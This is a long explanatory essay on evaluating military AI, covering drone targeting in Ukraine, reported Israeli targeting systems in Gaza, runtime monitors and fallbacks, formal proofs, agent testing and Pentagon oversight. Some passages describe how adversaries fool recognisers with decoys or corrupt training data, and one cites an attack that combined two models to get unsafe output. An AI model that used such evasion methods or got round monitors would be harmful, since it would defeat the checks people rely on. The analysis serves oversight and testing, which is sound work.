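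But the ranges are round figures and don't come from a controlled trial. Units that receive the modules may have better pilots or choose easier targets. A drone that reaches its target may fail to explode, hit where it does no real damage, or hit a decoy. A fairer comparison would give crews drones with and without the module in random order and count the vehicles destroyed per drone launched.

The gain is also little evidence of whether a program can find targets by itself, because the pilot has already chosen the target. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. That is one developer's estimate, but it is plausible because the enemy tries to change how its vehicles look, whereas the physics of steering stays the same in war, as it does for AI fighter pilots.

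### How far Ukraine's data represent another war

In December 2024, Reuters reported that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored 2 million hours of footage since 2022. By comparison, Steckler puts the latest dataset from Waymo, the driverless-car company, at more than 500,000 hours. In January 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country would let its allies train AI models on its combat data.

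Waymo records its data where its cars will drive, and Ukraine's footage is similarly suited to next month's fighting on the same front. It is much less suited to a war in the western Pacific, because it shows many Russian vehicles on farmland, often from small, low-flying drones, but few warships on the open ocean or Chinese launchers in forested mountains. Millions more hours of this footage would not make up for missing data from the sea. Steckler quotes an executive at a maker of uncrewed ships who says that these vessels still detect whales and dolphins less well than people do because there is too little training data.

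Some of the footage should still be useful elsewhere. Other armies use Russian equipment, and smoke, motion blur and half-hidden vehicles look similar in many places. American drones that did badly early in the war improved when their makers developed and tested them in Ukraine, which suggests that earlier tests had been a poor guide to performance there and that data from the front helped. Testing a recogniser on winter footage withheld from its training, as weather researchers did with strong storms, would show how well it copes with a new season, but not how well it would cope with a new enemy.

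A new enemy will also have studied this war. Steckler describes plywood and inflatable decoys used by Russia and Ukraine, and cloaks that hide body heat. He also cites reports that China is training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera just by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. A model trained on Ukrainian footage may learn to recognize the decoys Russia used there, but another army could use different ones.

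The archive is also a selected sample. Ukrainian units earn points for hits they can prove on video, and they can exchange the points for equipment. They therefore have more reason to upload clear successes than a flight that lost its video feed or an attack on a wooden decoy tank. A developer who treats the uploaded clips as typical would overestimate how visible targets are and might never see cases where the drone failed.

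### Targeting systems in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military's AI system Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the officers, the military had checked several hundred of the names by hand, found that about 90 percent were correct, and then approved the system for wide use. They said personnel often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

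The Israeli military disputes this description. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and check that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives. It has not published its own error rate. Both accounts could be partly true, because the officers described what they saw in practice, while much of the military's reply concerned its rules.

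If the 90 percent figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. Sampling error is a fairly small part of the uncertainty. If the checkers had sampled 300 names, for instance, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 86 to 93 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 wrong names. A bigger problem is how the checkers judged a name correct. If they used the same phone records and informants as the system, they may have repeated its mistakes. The result would also depend on whether they counted a policeman or a former member as a militant. And the figure doesn't measure how many militants the system missed.

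An error rate for names also doesn't measure civilian harm. An attack on a correctly identified fighter at home may kill his family, and a wrong name may never lead to an attack. *+972*'s sources said commanders had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant. The military denied having a policy of killing people in their homes and said it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually. If the sources' account is right, many civilians could have died even with perfect identification, because commanders decided how many civilian deaths to allow.

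Another Israeli system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that it had produced 100 targets in a day, compared with 50 a year in the past. Like the figures for Maven, these figures measure output. Judging accuracy would also require a count of how many targets were wrong under each method.

The clearest public example of a machine error in Gaza is a mistranslation. On Democracy Now!, Khlaaf described an Associated Press investigation that found software had confused the Arabic for "payment" with a word for part of a weapon, which could have put innocent people on a target list. The Associated Press reported that the first person to check the translation missed the error and that an officer caught it later. The case shows that human checks can work and that one check may not be enough, but it does not show how many similar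 errors nobody caught. The military told the Associated Press that AI tools make its intelligence work faster and more accurate and had often reduced civilian casualties, but it did not provide figures that would let anyone check this.

### What a military would have to record

A public error rate for the Iran campaign would require a count of mistaken strikes and a count of examined strikes. The UN mission investigated the strikes on Minab and Lamerd, but dividing those two by the campaign's 13,000 strikes would not give an error rate, because nobody has examined the others to the same standard. Brian Hudson, writing for *Foreign Policy in Focus*, reports that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, so analysts also have few strikes planned without Maven in the same war to use as a comparison.

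When journalists and campaigners asked whether AI had been used in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine this, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. A force that wants to learn from its next war would need to log every AI recommendation automatically, including the ones people reject. Each entry should record the software version, the data behind the recommendation, how long a person spent on it and whether they accepted it. Without the rejected recommendations, nobody can calculate how often the software was wrong or how often people corrected it.

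The force would then have to find out what was really there. Investigators could examine 1,000 strikes chosen at random, since 13,000 would be too many to examine in detail. If 20 of those were mistakes, the estimated error rate for the campaign would be about 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 3 percent. The investigators should work independently of the unit that chose the targets and use evidence that the targeting staff did not have, such as later images, witnesses and captured records. To estimate missed targets, they would also have to search a random selection of places that the software had passed over. Some findings would remain uncertain, especially about whether a particular person was a fighter.

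A force can compare the software with people without leaving any strike unchecked. A second team of analysts could judge a random sample of proposed targets before any attack, without seeing the software's recommendations, and investigators could later compare the analysts' judgments and the software's recommendations with their own findings. The force could measure the staff's vigilance in exercises by slipping known errors into the target list, much as airport security software shows screeners false images of weapons. It would have to keep those errors out of the live list, and people would probably be more careful in an exercise than on the first night of a war.

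All of this would measure how well the system performed in the war, but to test the transfer assumption the force also needs predictions made before the war. Testers should write down, for instance, that they expect the recogniser to find 80 percent of launchers in clear weather and 50 percent in smoke, and the staff to catch nine in ten wrong targets. If the wartime figures came out close to these, that would be some evidence that the force can trust its peacetime tests for similar systems. The evidence would still come from only one enemy and one climate, even if the war included thousands of strikes.

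Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of these results secret, since an enemy who learned that a recogniser fails in fog would move in fog. That justifies withholding the details, but not hiding whether anybody checked. Inspectors with security clearance could review the full log and publish the overall error rate, the sample size and the method without revealing the conditions in which the system is weakest.

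## Arguments from design, and the decision to field

Engineers who cannot sample a system's behaviour in war can still reason from how it is built. A fuse protects a circuit from surges nobody has measured because its wire melts above a certain current, whatever the cause. For an AI system, such arguments replace a question about the model's behaviour with a question about the world, which is often easier to answer.

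### Proof over a stated range

A proof can cover every input in a range, including inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a tiny neural network takes an approaching object's speed x and distance d, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and calculates an alarm score

s = 3 max(0, x − d) − 2 max(0, x + d − 0.9).

The network warns the crew if s is above 1. Engineers want to be sure that it warns of every fast, close object, with x between 0.8 and 1 and d between 0 and 0.2. In that range, x − d is at least 0.6 and x + d − 0.9 is at most 0.3, so s is at least 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.2, and the network always warns. The true minimum of s is 1.6, higher than this bound, because those two extremes cannot occur together. In a large network this gap grows from layer to layer until the bound is useless, and exact methods can take far too long.

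The best-known real example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues analysed a version made of 45 small networks, each with five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. For most of the networks, they proved that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, within a stated range, and approaching. They also found inputs that violated another desired property.

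This worked because the inputs were physical quantities, so the engineers could write down what "straight ahead" meant, whereas nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make a picture of a missile launcher. Researchers can prove that small changes to a particular picture won't change its label, but a new kind of camouflage changes the picture more than that. A proof also doesn't cover inputs outside its range or a sensor that reports the wrong distance. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that networks proved safe in exact arithmetic could still fail in practice because real computers round numbers.

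### Operating envelopes

Limiting the conditions in which a system may operate leaves less to prove or test. Driverless-car companies specify in what weather, on what types of road and at what speeds a car may drive itself. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) suggests adapting this practice to military AI, but warns that the conditions of war are contested and much harder to list.

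Physical limits make the most reliable envelopes. An attack drone that flies at 30 metres per second and carries fuel for 20 minutes cannot travel more than 36 kilometres, however badly its target recogniser performs. A commander who launches it over open sea, 50 kilometres from the nearest coast, does not need to know how it would respond to objects on land, such as a school bus. The fuel limit does not protect ships within the drone's range, so the commander still has to assume that no hospital ship or ferry full of refugees will enter that area.

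Envelopes that exist only on paper are weaker. Nothing stopped the crew at Dhahran from running their Patriot battery far longer than its designers had expected. Commanders at war also have strong reasons to leave an envelope, since staying inside it may mean switching off a useful weapon during an attack. If a force relies on a paper limit, it should at least decide in advance who may waive it.

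### A monitor with a proven fallback

Engineers can also let an unproven program control a machine while a much simpler one watches it and takes over if necessary. Suppose a learned model steers an uncrewed patrol boat at 15 metres per second. The boat can slow down by 1.5 metres per second every second, and the monitor needs one second to react. The boat then needs

15 × 1 + 15² / (2 × 1.5) = 90 metres

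to stop. If the monitor cuts in whenever radar shows something within 90 metres ahead, the boat will not ram a stationary object, whatever the model was trying to do.

The calculation depends on the radar detecting the object in time and the object staying still. If another boat approaches at 5 metres per second, it covers 55 metres in the 11 seconds before the patrol boat stops, so the monitor would have to act at 145 metres. Stopping must also be safe, which it usually is in a harbour, but a stationary boat under fire is an easy target.

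The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have had a good monitor of this kind since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the ground and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved more than ten pilots. Pulling up is a good fallback in peace or war because it is nearly always better than hitting the ground. A ship's missile warning system has no such fallback. If the monitor flags the classifier's output as unreliable and stays silent, a missile may hit the ship, but if it sounds the alarm, the crew may shoot down a friendly aircraft.

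### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to flag when a system has left the conditions it was trained on. A simple version uses the features the model calculates to measure how far each new image lies from the nearest training images. The developers might set the threshold so that it flags 1 percent of peacetime images. Such a detector might well have caught the failure of General Simpson's recogniser, if overhead images produced features unlike those of the oblique training images.

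Whether an input counts as unfamiliar depends on the measure. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models then assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the photographs. Later detectors avoid this mistake, but developers can test a detector only on the unfamiliar inputs they have thought of. Detecting unfamiliar images also won't help distinguish a drill from an attack when a column of trucks looks the same in both.

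Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images doesn't settle what to do with them. If smoke and jamming make 60 percent of wartime images unfamiliar, the system will return most of its work to the crew when they are busiest. The force would then need enough trained people to do that work by hand, and they may be out of practice after years of relying on the system.

### A worked case for a ship's missile-warning classifier

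Suppose a navy wants to install a learned classifier that warns a frigate's crew of anti-ship missiles, and the frigate may have to fight a major navy for the first time. The figures below are invented. The navy's main claim is that the classifier's warnings will give the crew at least 20 seconds to respond to 95 percent of the missiles fired at the ship.

The designers add a simple rule that sounds the alarm for any object closing on the ship faster than 250 metres per second and flying below 100 metres. The classifier can sound the alarm for other objects but can never cancel an alarm triggered by the rule. Intelligence officers estimate that 70 percent of the enemy's missiles would trigger the rule. The rest fly too slowly or dive from high altitude.

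Geometry sets the time available. For a radar 25 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, the radar horizon in kilometres is about

4.12 × (√25 + √5) ≈ 29.8.

A missile at 900 metres per second covers that distance in about 33 seconds.

| Claim | Evidence | Why it should hold in war | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast, low missile comes into view 33 seconds before impact | The calculation above | Geometry does not change | Lower or faster missiles, or a coastline that hides them |
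| The radar tracks 98 percent of missiles within 5 seconds | It tracked 147 of 150 target drones in time | Enemy missiles reflect radar much as the drones do | Jamming or stealthier missiles |
| The rule sounds the alarm for every track that meets its conditions | Proof of the rule's software for all track values | The software does not learn | Wrong speed or height in the track |
| **Weakest link:** the classifier detects 95 percent of the other missiles | It detected 190 of 200 in trials and simulations | Wartime missiles look similar to the classifier | New missiles, decoys or unusual flight paths |
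| The crew responds within 20 seconds | Timed exercises | Training carries over | Fear, tiredness or too many false alarms |

If everything works as it did in the trials, the share of missiles that produce a warning is

0.98 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 97 percent,

which supports the main claim. If the classifier detects nothing in war, the share falls to 0.98 × 0.7, or about 69 percent. So the design limits the damage from a complete failure of the learned component, but only while the enemy uses the expected mix of missiles. An enemy who discovers the rule can send only missiles that do not trigger it, and every warning will then depend on the classifier.

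The classifier is the weakest part of the system because engineers have no theory that predicts how it will treat a type of missile that wasn't in its training data, and a missed missile leaves nothing on the screen. Jamming could be just as harmful, but the crew would probably notice it, and engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a jammer must be to work.

The navy could test this link by training a copy of the classifier without one type of missile and then trying it on that type, much as weather researchers withheld strong storms. It could also let the captain lower the rule's speed limit once civilian flights have left the area, though this would cause more false alarms. Without such measures, the case supports installing the classifier as an extra source of warnings, but not removing lookouts or letting it fire the ship's guns.

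### AI agents and evidence that expires

The frigate's classifier does one job and doesn't change until somebody updates it. Arguments from design are harder to make for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network and promised to test it rigorously. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

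Richard and colleagues examined what could justify such a promise. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents, interviewed about a dozen experts, and identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the practices depend on.

| What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each | It invents new sequences of actions |
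| They know the inputs in advance | It decides what to look up |
| Its connections to other systems are fixed | It gains tools and helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | An early variation changes every later step |
| Results stay valid until somebody changes the system | Its memory changes its behaviour |
| Its objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
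| Tested parts predict the whole | Agents pass each other messages that nobody specified |
| An operator can supervise it | It acts faster than people can check |

In one of their examples, a system that reassigns units might move a repair team between two support areas, or move the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who grouped both moves under "unit reassignment" and sampled only the repair team's move would learn nothing about the dangerous one.

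In one experiment, two models each complied with less than 3 percent of an attacker's requests, but when the attacker combined them, they produced unsafe output 43 percent of the time. A force that tests its agents one at a time could miss this kind of weakness, although the experiment involved a deliberate attacker rather than a military staff.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim that such a system will work in war. They think testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature. A tester might show that an agent is reliable for a particular planning role, that evaluators can recognise a bad plan from its steps even when the final answer looks fine, or that results vary between runs by no more than a stated amount. A separate program, which is another monitor, could also check high-consequence actions before they take effect, but only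 against rules that somebody has thought of. For the reassignment system, it might block any order that moves a protecting unit without the commander's approval.

Their most practical proposal is that evidence should expire, under conditions set in advance and with a named owner. The trigger could be a new model, a new agent in the team or a measured change in behaviour. A force could detect such a change by keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, giving it some of the same live inputs as the system in use, and comparing their answers.

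Nobody yet knows how large a change should trigger a new test, which Richard and colleagues call a primary unresolved issue. They inferred the weaknesses of existing methods by reasoning and did not test any agents, and classified programmes may have solutions they could not see. Much of the peacetime evidence would also expire on the first day of a major war, because the outbreak is about the clearest sign that this evidence no longer applies. That is when commanders are least able to do without the system, so an expiry condition is useful only if it comes with a plan for that day, such as a reduced role that the system may keep until new evidence arrives.

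### Testing duties and the people who carry them out

US policy already demands much of this for weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. After fielding the weapon, the military must monitor whether changes in it or its surroundings require more tests.

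The directive's definition of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It calls for an acceptable risk of unintended attacks, not the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would meet that standard. It sets no number for sufficient confidence. This is reasonable, because a warning system and a weapon that finds and attacks targets on its own need different standards, but it leaves the officials who approve a weapon to decide how much of the transfer assumption to accept without evidence.

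Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them before fielding. Senior officials must review a weapon again if its expected environment or the enemy's countermeasures change substantially. But operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships from sudden attacks need no senior review if they fire only at objects such as missiles. The frigate's classifier could therefore control a gun without that review, although the testing duties would still apply. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, which is likely to arise just as a war begins. The directive does not cover software outside weapon systems, so it probably does not apply to a language model that summarises intelligence for planners.

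It is hard to tell how well the review works. According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the review under the directive's 2012 version. Perhaps no weapon had needed it, or perhaps the reviews were secret.

The Pentagon has also cut the staff who oversee testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its operational test office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He expected to save $300 million a year. Staffing was back up to 45 by September. The office had 173 weapon programmes to oversee that year, so the number per civilian post rose from about 1.4 to 3.8.

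*Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026) reports that staff said they had received more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. The report also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and its published summary names no faulty weapon that reached troops. If one has, its faults may not be discovered until a war, as happened with the Mark 14 torpedo.

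Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for the military to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. That is enough time to test a language model on thousands of written scenarios, but too short to wait for the next large exercise. A force that holds one such exercise a year would replace most versions before it could test them with real staffs. There is still a good argument for speed, because the new model may be better than the old one and fix some of its faults. A sensible compromise would be to allow quick replacement for summaries and translation, but require new evidence before a model helps to choose targets.

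GAO's October 2026 report on responsible AI examined how the Pentagon applies its own principles for safe and trustworthy AI, and counted 378 AI uses across the department as of February. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the auditors' survey of officials from ten projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, four said their requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

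Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and finding risks may be a sign of careful work. The three officials who did not know about monitoring are the bigger worry, because outdated evidence cannot be withdrawn on time if nobody is watching the system. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that only three of the ten posts in the office responsible for the principles were filled, and that the department's coordinating council on the subject did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to clarify the council's duties and address staffing, but NPR reported that it had not carried them out by 22 October. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are hurrying to set up a new command for autonomous warfare, so the workload will probably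 grow.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 reliability became the subject of a public dispute. The January strategy called for models with no usage restrictions beyond the law. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not object to such weapons in principle and thought they might one day be critical for defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable.

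Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use and that the law and their own policies already set limits. They also argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations, because a commander cannot call a company for permission in the middle of an attack. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic then challenged the government in court.

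Much of the dispute was over who decides, which a failure rate would not settle. On reliability, neither side published test results for Claude in an autonomous weapon. Anthropic knows better than anyone how its models behave, and its warning is more credible because it gave up government business to keep the restriction. But it knows much less about particular missions, and a blanket restriction would apply equally to a drone hunting people in a city and one hunting warships in an empty ocean. The Pentagon knows the missions, and its directive would require evidence for each weapon if officials follow it. However, the Pentagon had just cut the office that checks such evidence, which makes this answer less persuasive.

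### Fielding early or waiting

Those who want to field AI early point out that delay also leads to deaths. The alternative to an imperfect program is usually a crew under stress, like the one on the *Vincennes*. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as NPR reported. Early use also gives crews time to learn a system's faults before they depend on it.

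How much confidence this argument needs depends on the design. Suppose a crew alone misses 10 percent of missiles. With a classifier that replaces part of the watch, the ship misses 5 percent if the classifier works in war as it did in trials, and 30 percent if it does not. If q is the probability that the trial results carry over, the navy should expect fewer misses with the classifier when

5q + 30(1 − q) < 10,

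which means q must be above 0.8. Peacetime trials alone cannot establish that. But if the classifier can only add warnings to a full watch, the ship should miss about 10 percent even when the classifier fails, as long as false alarms do not distract the crew. Fielding it then makes sense even if q is quite low. So a navy that is unsure about the transfer assumption may do better to change the classifier's role than to argue over the exact value of q.

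People who prefer to wait can reasonably reply to the comparison with human error that ships with the same software, like banks with the same models, may all make the same mistake at once. An enemy who finds the flaw can use it against the whole fleet before anyone fixes it. An average error rate doesn't show this, because it counts 50 ships lost one at a time over a year the same as 50 lost in a day. Browne and Bailey accept that thorough testing may take thousands of simulated missions and slow deployment, but think the potential harm from failure in combat justifies it.

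The balance also depends on whether a war is already under way. If the chance of war in the next six months is 2 percent, there is a 98 percent chance that a six-month delay will cause no deaths in battle. A Ukrainian unit loses people every week, and it can test a drone against the real enemy while it waits. So the case for speed is much stronger at the front than in a peacetime navy, even one whose leaders speak of a wartime footing.

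Waiting is worthwhile only if it will produce better evidence. Another year of quiet patrols would provide almost no evidence of how the frigate's classifier treats an unfamiliar missile, but a month of trials in which a skilled opposing team tried to fool it might provide a lot. The officers who want to wait should be able to name the test they are waiting for, and those who want to field the classifier now should have to explain why they have not run that test.

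## Correcting doctrine and systems once a war has begun

Some errors will survive any amount of peacetime testing, so a force has to correct them during the war. In *Military Science in an Age of Peace*, a lecture published in 1974, the British historian Michael Howard said he was tempted to declare that whatever doctrine the armed forces were working on was wrong, and that this did not matter. What did matter was "their capacity to get it right quickly when the moment arrives". He compared peacetime planners to a navigator in fog who works out the ship's position from the last known landmark, and whose error grows as the ship sails on. He thought peacetime study was still useful for keeping doctrine from being too badly wrong.

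According to the political scientist Barry Posen, armed forces hold on to doctrine because they spend most of their existence at peace, with no reliable test of what they can do, and because people entering their first battle need shared routines to hold together. Doctrine gives them a certainty that is partly fictional. It also provides a baseline, because commanders who never agreed on a way of fighting can't easily tell whether a change has helped. But routines that units have drilled thoroughly enough to hold up at the start of a war may be hard to change soon afterward.

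Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer and historian, argues in *On Flexibility* (2011) that several things help armies recover from surprises, including doctrine that allows more than one way of fighting, versatile equipment, commanders who improvise, and a fast way to spread lessons. One of his cases is the German air defence in July 1943, when British bombers blinded its radars by dropping clouds of foil strips. Within weeks the Germans were relying much more on fighter pilots who found the bombers by eye, in the light of searchlights and fires. They switched quickly partly because some pilots had already been testing this method.

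Forces can also delay a correction for years in peacetime. Observers of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 reported that guns were effective when fired from behind cover, but senior British officers rejected the method. At Le Cateau in August 1914, Brigadier General John Headlam ordered two batteries from cover back to exposed positions, and the British lost the battle after eight hours of bombardment. By 1915 Headlam was helping to update the army's methods, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. The army took about a year of war to correct a doctrine it had left alone for nine years of peace. That supports Howard's point about speed, but the correction came after the gunners at Le Cateau had fought under the wrong doctrine.

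Doctrine written in peacetime sometimes suits the next war. *Lessons from the Past*, from the Association of the United States Army, describes how the US Army took 13 years and three manuals after the Vietnam War to produce a doctrine that was "right enough". The 1986 manual suited the 1991 Gulf War well, though it left out many of the problems the Army met in later wars.

### Wars that leave no time for correction

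One objection to Howard is that a war may end before an army can correct its doctrine. France had six weeks in 1940, and the ground war against Iraq in 1991 lasted 100 hours. Steckler expects a major war to remove many bureaucratic obstacles to the changes that AI would require in the US military, but he warns that the next one may not leave time to adjust.

The objection is strongest for the first decision to use nuclear weapons. If a warning system reports an attack that isn't happening and a leader launches missiles in response, no later update to the system can undo the launch. Howard's argument therefore applies only where a force can survive its first errors and the war outlasts the time needed to correct them. A force that expects to fix a system during the war should be able to estimate how long the fix will take.

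### The US Navy and Air Force over North Vietnam

Two American services flew versions of the same fighter, the F-4, over North Vietnam and corrected their mistakes differently, which makes them an unusually good comparison. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) traces what each did. The services first fought North Vietnamese MiG fighters in April 1965, and within months both could see that they were doing worse than expected.

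The Air Force mainly blamed its equipment, and worked on guns, missiles and better warning of approaching MiGs. The Navy ordered the investigation behind the Ault Report in 1968 and opened a fighter school, Top Gun, late that year. Experienced combat pilots taught there, and students practised against aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance. The first class graduated in April 1969, and more than 200 aviators had been through the school by mid-1972. The Air Force did not form its first squadron for this kind of practice until October 1972.

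The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in late 1968 and resumed in 1972, which allows a comparison of results before and after the pause. The earlier figures start in October 1967 and end in October 1968 for the Navy and March 1968 for the Air Force.

| Service | Before the bombing halt | January 1972 to January 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | 9 MiGs shot down, 6 aircraft lost (1.5 to 1) | 24 MiGs shot down, 2 aircraft lost (12 to 1) |
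| Air Force | 27 MiGs shot down, 24 aircraft lost (1.1 to 1) | 48 MiGs shot down, 24 aircraft lost (2 to 1) |

Angevine describes the Air Force's ratio as declining, presumably compared with its record for all of 1965–68, but it rose from this lower baseline. The gap between the services in the second period is probably not due to luck. Of the 98 aircraft shot down on both sides, 26 were American, and if those losses had fallen at random, the chance of the Navy having two or fewer would have been below 1 percent. Still, two more losses would have halved the Navy's ratio of 12 to 1.

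Angevine concludes that training made the main difference. After the war, Air Force F-4 crews also named the Navy's training as the most important reason for its success. But the Navy had a better missile too. The latest version of its Sidewinder scored 23 kills in 50 shots, while a new Air Force version scored 4 in 31 attempted launches. At the Air Force's rate, the Navy's 50 shots would have produced about six kills, and its overall kill ratio would have been nearly 4 to 1. Training may also explain some of the difference in missile performance, since crews who knew the missile's limits wasted fewer shots.

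The two services also differed in their pilots' experience and in the warning they received of MiGs. The Air Force avoided sending pilots on a second tour until every pilot had done one, and by June 1968 its fighter pilots over North Vietnam averaged 240 hours in their type of aircraft, down from more than 500 in 1965. Navy crews served repeated tours, and Navy controllers on ships off the coast worked closely with Top Gun graduates. After the Air Force opened its own warning centre in July 1972, its kill ratio improved to almost 4 to 1, and at least three of its six later losses to MiGs came while the centre's system was not working. Training was probably an important cause, but comparing Navy crews who had and had not attended Top Gun would give better evidence than comparing two services that differed in many other ways.

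The delays are clearer than the causes. The Navy took about three years from the first fights to order a full investigation, then only about a year to graduate its first class. It could also spread what the school taught during a pause of more than three years in regular air combat over the North, which an enemy will not usually allow.

### GPS-guided weapons under jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the enemy adapted much faster. Excalibur is an American artillery shell guided by GPS signals, which Russian forces can jam. Patt (2024) told Congress in *Too Critical to Fail* that the shell's success rate fell from 70 percent to 6 percent in six weeks, citing Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post describe a slower fall, from more than 50 percent in early 2023 to below 10 percent over several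 months. The two accounts may cover different units or periods.

According to the Ukrainian assessments, crews also fired far fewer shells later on, and many of the impacts went unobserved. When a weapon becomes less effective during a war, crews often stop using it, and engineers lose the data they need to find the fault or check a repair. Ukraine eventually abandoned Excalibur, and the United States stopped supplying it.

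The manufacturer did correct another weapon, the JDAM, a kit that adds GPS guidance to ordinary bombs. According to the Ukrainian assessments, it arrived in February 2023 and began missing within weeks, by as much as three-quarters of a mile. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* cites leaked American documents that also suggested jamming was a problem. An improved version arrived in May, Russia stepped up its countermeasures, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. The fix therefore took up to three months and began to lose its effect within about two. Even so, the JDAM hit its target more than 60 percent of the time for much of the year.

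A third weapon, the GLSDB, took longer to correct. It combines a small guided bomb with a rocket motor so that crews can launch it from the ground. *Ukraine's long-range glide bomb blunted by Russian jamming* (Stone, 2024) reported in May 2024 that jamming had kept many of the bombs from hitting their targets since their introduction earlier that year. An upgraded version was ready to go to Ukraine in March 2025, after 19 test firings, according to *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (Reuters, 2025). Even if all 19 had succeeded, the rule of three would only have put the failure rate below about 16 percent against the jamming the testers used. An analyst quoted in *Shell shock* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025) expected the Russians to learn to counter the new version within a few months.

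Suppose each repair works for L weeks before the enemy counters it, and the next repair takes F weeks. The weapon then works well for a share of the war equal to

L / (L + F).

If a repair lasts 8 weeks and the next one arrives 12 weeks after it stops working, the weapon works well 40 percent of the time. Cutting that wait to 2 weeks raises the share to 80 percent, even if each repair still lasts 8 weeks.

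A force can sometimes change its tactics sooner than its equipment. Ukrainian units used drones to attack known jammers before firing guided rockets. Ukraine's military command also asked for older rockets that scatter small bombs over a wide area, because these are unguided and jamming does not affect them. An American official told the *Post* that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes provided solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples.

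### What slows the repair of an AI system

Suppose a drone's target recogniser starts missing vehicles because the enemy has adopted a new kind of netting. Somebody has to notice the problem, find the cause, collect pictures of the netting, retrain the model, test the new version and install it on the drones.

To notice that a system has become less accurate, staff need to know which of its answers were right. Suppose the recogniser's accuracy has fallen from 80 percent to 60 percent, and staff raise the alarm if at most 34 of 50 checked answers are correct. They have about a 90 percent chance of catching the drop, and about a 3 percent chance of a false alarm if accuracy has not changed. But if they can check only one answer in ten, they need 500 uses to collect those 50. A unit that uses the recogniser five times a day would need more than three months, unless it pools its results with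 other units.

A drop in accuracy is not enough to identify its cause. Dirty lenses, weak video signals and an earlier software update could all produce results much like those caused by netting, and many of the drones that fail never return with their recordings. People may also blame the crews, as the US Navy did during the long effort to fix the Mark 14 torpedo.

The developers then need labelled pictures of vehicles under the netting, and those vehicles are in enemy territory. Pictures used for training can't also be used for a fair test. If the developers have 200 and train on 150, a score of 40 out of the remaining 50 would be compatible with a true accuracy between about 67 and 89 percent.

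Retraining a small vision model often takes only hours and may be the quickest part of correcting a system. A force usually can't retrain a commercial language model this way. It can change the model's instructions or the documents it receives, but it may have to ask the developer to correct a fault in the model itself.

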